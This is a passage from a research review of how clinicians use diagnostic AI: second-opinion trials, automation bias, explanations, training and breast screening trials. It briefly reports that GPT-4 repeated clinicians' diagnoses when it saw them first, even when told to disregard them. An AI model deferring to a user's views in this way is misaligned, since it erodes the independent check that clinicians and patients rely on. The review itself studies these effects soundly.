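In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to GPT-4 and others only conventional resources. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, and those who used it scored significantly lower than GPT-4 alone. One proposed explanation was that the physicians had too little practice writing prompts.

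A team that included some of the same researchers then tried to design a better way for clinicians and AI to work together. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had GPT-4 analyse a case itself, list where its analysis agreed and disagreed with the clinician's, criticise each suggested diagnosis and invite discussion. They randomly assigned 70 US physicians to see the AI's analysis either before or after giving their own answers. Graders scored up to six written cases per physician for the reasoning, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

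Physicians averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when it went first. The difference between 82% and 85% could easily be due to chance. The AI alone averaged 87% in the detailed results, while the abstract gives 90%. Neither group that used the AI did better than the AI alone, but the trial had only 30 AI answers, too few to detect a small difference.

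In the second-opinion group, physicians' scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose after they saw the AI's advice in 52 cases and fell in 12. That is a good ratio, but in about 8% of cases the physician would have done better without the AI.

The AI's advice may also have been less independent when it came after the clinician's. In the analysis of 58 cases that Amoei and colleagues describe, which comes from this trial, the AI repeated many more of the clinician's diagnoses when it saw them before answering. It also included all of the clinician's suggested next steps in 52% of cases when it went second, compared with 24% when it went first. Everett and colleagues found that the clinician's answers sometimes influenced the AI even when they told it to disregard them. A hospital that wants a second opinion with different errors should therefore have the AI answer before it sees the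 clinician's answer.

The later trial used the same cases and scoring as Goh and colleagues' trial, so the new way of working may explain why physicians benefited this time. But its participants also had more experience with AI. In the later trial, 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier one.

### Certified software and a missing comparison

In the ALLIANCE trial, Kremer, Knitza and colleagues tested Prof. Valmed, a language-model product with European certification for medical use. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that 82 physicians in Germany and Norway diagnosed three difficult rheumatology cases. Half of the physicians used the software and half used their usual resources. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 33.3% of the time with the software and 35.0% without it. The software alone was also right 33.3% of the time.

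The software did make physicians faster. They took 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 without it. They also had the correct diagnosis among their top three 49% of the time, compared with 39% without the software. It may have helped them consider more possibilities, but this difference could be due to chance. The study used only three cases, so the result depends heavily on which diseases the researchers chose. About three quarters of the physicians were not rheumatologists.

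The trial also shows that the software would have looked very helpful without a control group. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that physicians who used the software improved from 22.2% before consulting anything to 33.3% afterwards. Physicians who looked things up in the usual way improved about as much, from 23.3% to 35.0%.

Other studies lack this comparison. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed the same 40 cases before and after reading suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-career doctors and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. The model's suggestions probably produced much of this large improvement, since many doctors will not have seen these diseases before. But a second attempt with any source of help might have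 produced some of it.

The benefit of AI advice also depends on who receives it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. In a trial by Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, medical students who used a language model on three rheumatology cases did better than the model alone and better than students who used conventional resources. So beginners can sometimes improve on a model's answers, although Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest this is hard for people who perform worse than the AI.

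### Accepting wrong advice

The best-known reason for falling short is automation bias, in which clinicians accept wrong answers from the AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether training protects against it. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. One group received error-free suggestions, while researchers inserted serious errors into some of the other group's. Patel, who writes a newsletter on healthcare technology, reports that the errors affected three of the six cases and that physicians who received them averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% in the other group.

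The training evidently did not fully protect physicians from the AI's errors, but the trial does not show that they did worse with AI than they would have alone. The comparison group had correct advice, which presumably raised its score, so some of the gap may reflect that help rather than harm from the errors. A third group without AI would have separated the two effects. A good model would also make errors in fewer than half the cases, and errors that researchers insert may be easier or harder to notice than a model's own.

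A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested cues meant to help physicians spot the errors. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI worked on six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on accuracy ratings from three other language models. The physicians who saw these cues scored significantly higher.

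A warning about a particular case is more useful than a general reminder that AI makes mistakes, because the physician can see which answers to doubt. But language models tend to fail on the same cases, so the traffic light would probably be least reliable when the other three models would make the same mistake as ChatGPT.

### Ignoring good advice

Clinicians can also lose accuracy by rejecting correct advice. In the knee study, the radiologists were wrong and the AI was right in 284 readings, and the radiologists kept their own answer in 238 of them. The Moscow radiologists who missed 12 brain haemorrhages had access to AI results that flagged all 12.

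It is understandable that clinicians stick to their first answer. They know their own reasons but often see little of how the AI reached its answer, and they remain responsible for the patient. Committing to an answer may also make them reluctant to change it. All seven studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed asked for the clinician's answer first, a precaution against automation bias that may increase this reluctance.

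General advice to trust AI more, or less, can therefore help in one setting and do harm in another. The radiologists in the knee study would have scored 80% by always following the AI, three points more than they achieved. The endoscopists would have lost seven points by doing the same. Clinicians and AI can also succeed together even when clinicians reject most of the AI's good advice. In the ulcerative colitis study, clinicians rejected the AI's right answer about twice as often as they accepted it, but the two together still did better than either alone because clinicians were so often right to overrule the AI.

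### Counting the same evidence twice

Even a clinician who weighs advice carefully can mistake the AI's opinion for new evidence when it rests on facts the clinician has already used. Economists call this error correlation neglect.

Suppose 10% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease, and a positive blood test multiplies the odds of disease by six. A doctor who sees a positive test should raise the probability from 10% to 40%. An AI that sees only the same test also reports 40%. This adds no information, so the doctor should stay at 40%. A doctor who treats the AI's report as a second, independent sign of disease would multiply the odds by six again and arrive at 80%. If doctors start treatment above 50%, this patient would be treated because the doctor counted one test result twice.

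Amin and colleagues built a mathematical model of this mistake. In their model, the benefit of AI advice is the value of the information it adds to what the clinician already knows, minus a penalty for combining the two badly. Advice does harm when the penalty exceeds that value. Extra information can make decisions worse on average for a clinician who counts evidence twice, but not for a perfectly rational one, whose penalty is zero.

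The result depends on how much of the AI's information the clinician already has:

- If the overlap is small, the clinician benefits even from a weak AI. As the AI improves, it eventually does better alone than with the clinician.
- If the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes the clinician worse, and it would be better to withhold its advice. A stronger AI makes the pair better than either party alone, and a stronger one still does best by itself.
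- If the overlap is large, the clinician should never use the AI as an adviser. The clinician should decide alone while the AI is weak, and the AI should decide alone once it is strong.

This adds a reason to prefer an AI that differs from clinicians. Amin and colleagues describe overlap in information, which is different from overlap in the patients that the AI and the clinician get wrong. Still, an AI that draws on evidence the clinician lacks reduces the risk of double counting. A sepsis model that uses hundreds of old measurements might suit a busy doctor better than one that relies mainly on the latest blood pressure and temperature. Amin and colleagues' model also predicts that AI alone will eventually outperform clinicians who use AI, if the AI keeps improving and their use of it does not. This assumes that clinicians never learn to correct for the overlap.

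Some of the evidence that clinicians do neglect correlation comes from Agarwal and colleagues' radiology experiment, which is behind Collab-CXR, the collection of chest X-rays that Sun and colleagues later used to test deferral. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* describes the experiment, which had two versions and 140 radiologists in total. In one version, 107 radiologists each read 60 cases, 15 in each of four conditions: with or without the AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The order was random, so the researchers could separate the effect of the AI from that of the history.

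In Sun and colleagues' figures, the overall gain from AI advice was tiny. Amin and colleagues report that AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some circumstances, because the radiologists combined the AI's information with their own imperfectly. An average near zero can therefore include both patients who benefited from the advice and patients harmed by it.

Double counting could also explain why clinicians become too confident when an AI agrees with them. In the ALLIANCE trial, physicians' average confidence rose from 39% to 57% after they used the software, while their accuracy rose from 22% to 33%. Confidence rose in the control group too, so the software was not the only cause. But an overconfident clinician is less likely to order the further test that would reveal a mistake the clinician shares with the AI.

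### Can clinicians learn when to trust it?

Clinicians need to know where an AI tends to fail to overrule it well, and most experiments give them no chance to find out. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers that supplied Vaccaro and colleagues' 106 experiments. A typical participant judged about 30 cases in a single session, had no practice, and never learned the right answers. Only ten of the papers included conditions in which participants saw the correct answer after each case.

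With this feedback, people and AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and without it they tended to do worse (g = −0.17). The evidence is weak, because the estimated difference is only just compatible with no effect and no study randomly assigned participants to receive feedback. Still, the pooled results may underestimate what clinicians could achieve after months of using the same system.

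Clinicians will not learn this automatically from using the AI at work. A radiologist may never hear whether a scan they called clear later proved to show cancer, or may hear only years later, after forgetting the case. Berger and colleagues note that learning is difficult when feedback is late, unreliable or missing. A hospital could instead give clinicians a set of past cases with known outcomes, ask for their answers before and after they see the AI's, and then show them which disagreements they resolved wrongly. The same exercise would produce the four counts needed to tell whether clinicians are right more often than wrong when they overrule the AI, and when they defer to it.

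## Do explanations make clinicians better?

Clinicians often cannot tell which of an AI's answers to reject. One proposed remedy is to show them an explanation, meaning information about what a prediction was based on. An explanation could improve the decision at hand, expose a wrong prediction, or teach clinicians something they can use later without the AI.

An explanation that does one of these jobs well can do another badly. Suppose a clinician and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no diagnoses, and the AI is right on 70 of them. A clinician who can't tell when the AI is right and follows it half the time will get about 50 right. If explanations make the AI more convincing and the clinician follows it 80% of the time, that number rises to 62. But the clinician now accepts 24 of the AI's 30 wrong answers, up from 15.

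This problem affected much of the early research. Lai, Carton and Tan (2020) wrote in *Harnessing Explanations to Bridge AI and Humans* that they knew of no experiment in which explanations had clearly done more than increase people's trust in a model that was more accurate than the people using it. To find out whether explanations do more than persuade, researchers also have to show people wrong predictions.

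### What each kind of explanation can reveal

Some models, such as a risk score that adds up points for age and blood pressure, are simple enough for anyone to follow without a separate explanation. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a 2026 guide, calls this interpretability and uses "explainability" for methods that analyse an opaque model's predictions afterwards. The table lists the main kinds of explanation.

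| Explanation | What the clinician sees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | The parts of an image that most influenced the prediction | What the model detected there |
| List of factors | How much each fact, such as age, raised or lowered the prediction | Whether the fact causes the disease or only accompanies it |
| Similar cases | Past images with known diagnoses that the model treats as alike | Which resemblance matters |
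| Counterfactual | A changed image or record that would get a different prediction | Whether the change matters medically |
| Named features | Signs that clinicians already use, such as grey patterns in a mole | How the model recognised the sign |
| Written reasons | An argument for the diagnosis, usually from a language model | Whether the model actually reached its answer that way |

Heatmaps and other images are the most common kind of explanation. In skin cancer research, *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found them in 17 of 26 papers on explanations. These images show where the model found something but not what it found. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) give the example of a heatmap that highlights the lower left of a mole. A dermatologist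 who finds a suspicious feature there will assume that the model used it, but the model may have responded to a ruler or a pen mark in the same area.

The review *To explain or not to explain?* warns that lists of factors can also mislead clinicians, who may mistake a correlation for a cause. For example, the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk could have accurately listed asthma as a reason for that rating, even though the rating was dangerous.

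Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* and found that 88% considered it important for AI to explain a diagnosis. The physicians preferred a box around the abnormality together with a written report. But half of the participants trusted false diagnoses from the AI, so physicians' preferences are a poor guide to what protects them from errors.

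### Improving the decision at hand

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested heatmaps with both accurate and deliberately biased predictions. They gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

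Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A standard model's predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 5.2), and the same predictions with heatmaps raised it by 4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9). The heatmaps may have added about 1.5 points, but the two intervals overlap so much that the heatmaps may have added nothing.

Chanda and colleagues tried to give dermatologists a better explanation than a heatmap. They had 14 dermatologists mark the features of melanoma and harmless moles on 3,611 images, and trained a system to recognise those features. The system diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two melanoma features, and it showed their names and locations. The explanation therefore gave the actual basis for the diagnosis rather than a justification produced afterwards.

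The clinicians in the study averaged 66.2% accuracy alone, 72.3% with the AI's diagnoses and 73.2% when they also saw the explanations. The 0.9-point difference between the last two figures could easily be due to chance. But the explanations clearly raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses, by about 12%, and their trust in the system, by about 18%.

Other studies have found similarly small gains. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI and to 88.5% with a heatmap, but the heatmap's additional gain was not significant. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a follow-up with 76 dermatologists to Chanda and colleagues' study, explanations added a significant 2.8 points. Explanations of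 an accurate model's predictions probably help a little, but most of the benefit comes from the prediction. The evidence is also weak overall, since the review rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

Some explanations fail because they take too much effort to use. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) gave 302 dermatologists, trainees and other clinicians different kinds of help from the same neural network. Their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when the AI showed a probability for each of seven diagnoses, but did not improve when it showed similar images with known diagnoses. Participants spent 16.5 seconds on a case with similar images and 4.6 seconds with probabilities, and they opened fewer of the images over time.

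It is unclear which clinicians benefit most from explanations. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites research by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians and made no significant difference to experts. Chanda and colleagues found a slight tendency in the opposite direction. Clinicians who rarely used a dermatoscope, the magnifier for examining moles, did best with AI that gave no explanations and lost accuracy when explanations were added. One possible reason is that the explanations described features in specialist terms, which help only people who can check whether those features are present.

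### When a language model gives its reasons

A language model can explain its diagnosis in ordinary prose. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose the same 20 cases from text and scans. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to a diagnosis.

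The step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points compared with no AI. The single diagnosis raised it by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but neither gain was significant.

This is the largest benefit from an explanation in any of these experiments, but the radiologists who saw the reasoning also got better answers from the model. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75% when it gave a single diagnosis and 65% for the first diagnosis on its list. Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the better answers. When they adjusted for whether the model's answer and explanation were correct, radiologists still did better with the reasoning. But when they kept only the cases in which all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect, and radiologists scored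 94.0% with it and 95.8% with the list.

Spitzer and colleagues' results give little support for their conclusion that seeing a model's reasoning helps physicians find and correct its errors. When radiologists saw a wrong diagnosis with wrong reasoning, 30.4% of their answers matched the model's. When they saw only a single diagnosis and it was wrong, 30.6% did. The comparison is rough because the two outputs were wrong on different sets of cases, but it does not suggest that reading the reasoning made errors easier to spot.

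*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, offers a possible reason. If software marks a spot on a mammogram, a radiologist can check it at a glance, but checking a fluent argument for a diagnosis takes much the same thinking as making the diagnosis independently. The review presents this as a hypothesis because no trial has tested it directly.

### Exposing a wrong prediction

Jabbour and colleagues gave explanations an easy test by making the model's mistakes obvious. They trained some models to be biased, for example to predict pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps revealed this bias by highlighting signs of age, such as low bone density, when the prediction should have been based on the lungs.

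The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them. The estimated benefit of the heatmaps was 2.3 points after rounding (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they might have prevented more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse. Clinicians who saw them were still much less accurate than they had been without AI, even though the heatmaps highlighted the wrong part of the body.

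People can also trust a model when its explanations are nonsense. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020), 1,058 online participants guessed people's ages from photographs. Some saw a model's guess with a real heatmap, and others saw the same guess with random patches around the edge of the picture. The random patches did not significantly reduce trust in the model. Participants rated them 4.71 out of 7 for being clear and reasonable, compared with 5.37 for the real heatmaps. One participant noticed that the explanations highlighted the wrong parts of the picture but accepted the model's guesses because the ages seemed about right.

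These participants were not doctors, but radiologists can have the same difficulty. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, researchers falsely labelled eight clear chest X-rays as abnormal. The radiologists raised false alarms on 51.4% of them without AI and 86.0% with the false results. When a box also marked the supposed abnormality, the rate was 80.5%, and the drop from 86.0% could be due to chance. Most of the false alarms remained, even though a box should make a false alarm easier to dismiss by showing the radiologist exactly where to look.

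Expertise does not fully protect clinicians either. Tschandl and colleagues altered their network's probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked first. The typical participant had gained 9.5 points with the AI's help but lost 6.3 with the altered version, and participants at every level of experience were vulnerable. Participants who had learned to rely on the AI's good advice had no reliable way to notice when it became wrong.

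### Names for the remaining mistakes

Average accuracy hides whether an explanation persuades clinicians or helps them judge. In a published comment on Chanda and colleagues' study, Rosenbacke, Melhus and Stuckler distinguished three kinds of mistake:

- In a false confirmation error, the physician and the AI are both wrong, so the AI's agreement supports the mistake.
- In a false conflict error, the physician is right at first but switches to the AI's wrong answer.
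- In a true conflict error, the physician is wrong at first and rejects the AI's right answer.

Wies, Hauser and Brinker, who co-wrote the original study, responded in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors* (2024). They added the true confirmation error, in which the physician and the AI are both right at first but the physician then changes to a wrong answer. They also argued that counting errors is misleading without also counting the corresponding successes. The table gives the errors and successes for 1,508 diagnoses that physicians made first alone and later with the AI and its explanations.

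| First answers | Final answer right | Final answer wrong | Name of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI wrong | 19 | 131 | False confirmation |
| Physician right, AI wrong | 82 | 64 | False conflict |
| Physician wrong, AI right | 199 | 160 | True conflict |
| Physician right, AI right | 795 | 58 | True confirmation |

In 359 cases, the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right. Physicians stayed wrong in 170 of these cases when they saw only the AI's diagnosis, and in 160 when they also saw explanations. Rosenbacke and colleagues link such errors to distrust of a "black box" whose logic physicians cannot see. If distrust were the main cause, explanations should have prevented more than ten of the 170 errors. Practice may explain part of this reduction, because every physician saw the AI's diagnosis alone first and the explanations at least two weeks later.

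The explanations also made physicians slightly more likely to agree with the AI overall. Agreement with its wrong predictions rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, though this increase could be due to chance. The explanations seem to have persuaded physicians more than they improved their judgement. With explanations, physicians overruled the AI rightly 82 times and wrongly 160 times, so they still did not outperform it.

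The AI's advice and explanations seemed to make strong physicians less accurate. Among the 15 who had been at least as accurate as the AI without its help, errors rose from 26 to 38 in 205 diagnoses once they had it. This probably overstates the harm. Each had diagnosed only about 14 images, so some had presumably been lucky the first time and would have done worse on a second attempt anyway.

Researchers have since used the four categories to evaluate other systems. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* applies them to oncologists who use AI in treating lung cancer, and reports results for experts and non-experts separately. Using the categories is more useful than asking clinicians whether they trust a tool, because earlier research by Gaube and colleagues found that clinicians can express scepticism about an AI's advice and still follow it.

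### Can an explanation justify a single decision?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to make decisions about individual patients safer. A heatmap may look sensible when the prediction is wrong and strange when it is right, so a clinician cannot use it to decide which predictions to accept. Ghassemi and colleagues would rather rely on thorough testing of the model, including on patients from other hospitals.

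*Beware explanations from AI in health care* makes a related objection to explanations produced after the fact. The opaque model still makes the prediction, and a separate method tries to explain it. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, the paper calls the result "ersatz understanding" because people think they understand the model better when they don't. The dermatologists' increased confidence, with almost no increase in accuracy, fits this description.

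*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) questions whether these criticisms apply so generally and defends a role for explanations. Chanda and colleagues agree that testing is essential but think clinicians need to know what a diagnosis is based on, since they remain responsible for it. Their system avoids part of the objection because its diagnosis actually follows from the features it shows. The small effect on accuracy suggests that such an explanation is not enough by itself. Clinicians must also be able to tell whether the features are present and whether they justify the diagnosis.

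The criticism is weaker when people use explanations to study a model over many patients. An auditor who finds that heatmaps repeatedly highlight bone density in elderly patients has good reason to investigate, even if no single heatmap proves anything. In the hip-fracture audit, heatmaps pointed researchers to a possible weakness to test. Explanations may therefore be more useful to the people who decide whether to buy or keep a system than to a doctor who has only a few minutes with one patient.

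### Showing reliability and rival diagnoses

Software could show how often an AI has been right about similar patients instead of explaining how it reached its answer. Suppose an AI was right about 910 of its last 1,000 patients, including 860 of the 900 under 80 but only 50 of the 100 who were 80 or older. Its overall accuracy of 91% would encourage a doctor to trust it for everyone. A message that it had been right about only half the patients 80 or older would warn clinicians about a model like Jabbour and colleagues' biased one, without requiring them to interpret a heatmap.

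Someone has to choose what counts as a similar patient, and the hospital needs confirmed diagnoses for enough of them. If the AI was right about 14 of 20 similar patients, its true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%.

Clinicians may also ignore information about a system's uncertainty. Chanda and colleagues' system told clinicians when it was uncertain, but their trust in its uncertain predictions averaged 6.96, compared with 6.95 for its confident ones. Plainer warnings can work better, as the traffic lights did in the ChatGPT trial. Chu and colleagues also showed uncertainty simply, by giving a range of ages instead of a single guess. The range reduced the average error from 10.0 years to 8.0, about as much as a single guess with a good heatmap, and took less effort to interpret.

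Another proposal is to show the evidence for and against several diagnoses, so that the doctor compares them instead of accepting or rejecting one. Sokol and colleagues had this in mind when they suggested tools that point out evidence against the current diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues studied a ranked list, which is different, but their results show how such a tool could go wrong. When GPT-4's first diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, 80.0% of radiologists' answers matched that diagnosis. In three of the 20 cases, the right diagnosis was further down the list. The ranking may have encouraged radiologists to pick the top one.

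Lists of possible diagnoses can help in other settings. The most successful format in Tschandl and colleagues' experiment gave a probability for each of seven skin conditions. When the AI's first choice differed from their own diagnosis, participants usually kept theirs only if the AI ranked it second or third. This is sensible if the probabilities are good, but it did not protect participants when the researchers falsified them. A fair test of presenting evidence for and against each diagnosis would leave the diagnoses unranked and include cases where the AI is wrong.

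### Teaching clinicians what the model found

A lesson drawn from a model does not have to justify any single prediction, and clinicians can take their time over it. Tschandl and colleagues drew one from their network's predictions of pigmented actinic keratosis, a growth caused by long-term sun damage. People often misdiagnose this condition. The network was much better at recognising it, and heatmaps suggested why. When the network predicted this condition, it gave more weight to the skin around the growth than it did for other diagnoses.

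The researchers realised that the skin around an actinic keratosis is always sun-damaged, which is not necessarily true of the other conditions. Doctors tend to focus on the growth itself and miss this clue. After the researchers taught medical students to look for sun damage around the growth, the students' rate of correct diagnoses for actinic keratosis rose from 32.5% to 47.3%.

The students did not need the network once they knew what to look for. The lesson also depended on people with the medical knowledge to interpret the heatmaps, because a network that uses the background may have found either a real sign of disease or an accident of how someone took the photographs. Lai and colleagues had proposed tutorials of this kind for tasks where a model discovers patterns that people do not know, since people lack the intuition to make sense of explanations on the spot in such tasks and may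 need training first.

### What remains after the AI is gone

*Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether medical trainees learn from AI when nobody turns its findings into a lesson. In two experiments at a Chinese teaching hospital, 576 novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. All attended a lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases, then judged 30 scans, half of which showed cancer. Tissue tests confirmed the cancers, and three years of follow-up confirmed the benign cases.

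In the first experiment, some trainees saw the AI's analysis during the workshop. It outlined the suspicious spot, estimated the probability of cancer and listed seven measurements, such as the spot's size and density. When these trainees later worked without AI, they were right 71.0% of the time, compared with 67.8% for trainees who had never used it. This small gain came from fewer false alarms. Their sensitivity was 4.1 points lower, so they may have missed slightly more cancers, though this difference could be due to chance.

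The second experiment produced a larger effect. Trainees who used the AI for the first 15 scans and then lost access to it judged 87.7% of the remaining 15 correctly, compared with 77.8% for those who had worked alone throughout. The AI group had compared their own judgement with the AI's while making real decisions, which may teach more than watching someone else go through examples.

It is much less clear that explanations caused the learning. A third group in the second experiment saw only the outline and the probability during the workshop, not the measurements. They still scored 82.4% without AI, 4.7 points above the control group. He and colleagues describe this gain as smaller than the one from the full analysis in the first experiment, but that gain was only 3.2 points. The two gains come from different trainees and different sets of scans, so comparing them cannot show whether the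 measurements helped. Testing that would require randomly assigning trainees to use the same AI with or without the measurements.

The experiments also lacked a group that learned from an expert's annotations, which might have worked just as well. The researchers tested trainees soon after they used the AI, so nobody knows how much the trainees would have remembered months later. For experienced clinicians, the bigger concern is that relying on AI could erode skills they already have.

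Learning to diagnose is also different from learning to catch the AI's mistakes. When trainees in the first experiment had AI during the test, those who had also trained with it rejected 15.5% of its right answers, compared with 22.8% for those who had trained without it. But the two groups rejected about the same share of its wrong answers (65.5% and 66.7%).

In *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (2026), a group trained with AI detected 68% to 72% of cleft lip or palate cases in four rounds of ultrasound exams, compared with 55% to 63% for a traditionally trained group. But the study describes part of this comparison as being between radiologists "with and without AI support", so the results don't clearly show how well the AI-trained group could detect clefts without AI.

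### Learning the same mistakes

If many clinicians learn from one model, their errors may become more alike. He and colleagues tested this by combining the trainees' answers into imaginary committees of three that decided by majority vote. Committees whose members had used AI only in the workshop were right 73.3% of the time, compared with the 79.7% expected if their errors had been independent. This 6.4-point shortfall was slightly larger than the 5.1 points for trainees who had never used AI. Second opinions therefore helped a little less than the trainees' individual accuracy would suggest.

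The trainees who used AI for their first 15 scans had a shortfall of only 2.6 points, and their committees reached 93.2%. Working through cases with the AI may have helped them correct their individual mistakes instead of adopting a common approach. The study did not test whether the trainees had become more likely to make the same mistakes as the AI, which matters most to a hospital that wants clinicians to check the AI's work.

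People can pick up a model's faults as well as its strengths. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* finds that people take on less of an AI's bias when they are warned about its errors. A lesson based on a model should therefore include cases the model gets wrong, and tell students the correct diagnosis.

### Would a model built for clinicians' mistakes teach more?

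None of these experiments tested explanations from a model trained specifically on the patients clinicians misjudge. Such explanations might teach clinicians the most, because they would concentrate on what clinicians have yet to learn. The actinic keratosis lesson comes closest, since it addressed a condition that people often get wrong. But Tschandl and colleagues trained their network on ordinary examples of seven skin conditions, and looked for something to teach only after finding where it outperformed people.

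Special training may not make the lessons better. A model that neglects easy cases could teach clinicians bad habits for those patients. Some apparent mistakes by clinicians are faults in the data, as with the intensive care patients on breathing tubes. And a pattern that clinicians have overlooked may be too complicated for them to learn, like the many small effects in the heart-attack model.

A trial could settle this by randomly assigning trainees to learn the same conditions through lessons based on a model built for clinicians' mistakes, lessons based on an ordinary accurate model, or expert teaching. Several months later, researchers would test everyone without AI on new patients with confirmed diagnoses. The test would have to include patients whom clinicians already judge well, because learning to recognise the difficult ones might make trainees worse at the rest.

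## What trials of divided work have shown for patients

Most of the studies so far scored clinicians' diagnoses, often on old or invented cases. Breast screening is the main area where researchers have divided real cases between clinicians and AI and then followed the patients.

### Why interval cancers are a better test than agreement

Many European breast screening programmes, including the UK's, have two radiologists read each mammogram. In Germany, if either suspects cancer, they discuss the case with a senior radiologist and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Even with two readers, the German programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

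Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one, for example because a woman notices a lump. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* notes that they tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, and that more women die of them.

Interval cancers are diagnosed regardless of how the radiologists or the AI read the mammogram, so counting them doesn't reward an AI for missing the same cancers as radiologists, whereas a test of agreement can. Counting only the cancers found at screening can also mislead, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Finding more of these, known as overdiagnosis, leads to unnecessary treatment. A fall in interval cancers is better evidence that screening found tumours that would have caused harm.

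Even a perfect reader could not prevent every interval cancer (one found after a clear screening), since some tumours are invisible at screening. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) cite an estimate that about 22% of these cancers were visible in hindsight on the earlier mammogram.

### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, which were about 7% of the total.

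Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that radiologists could see the AI's score from the start. For scores of 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were told to finish their own reading before switching the marks on. They were supposed to recall every woman in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They recalled only 39% of these women, so they did not simply follow the AI.

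*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the main result after two years of follow-up. The table combines it with the earlier findings.

| | AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
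| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

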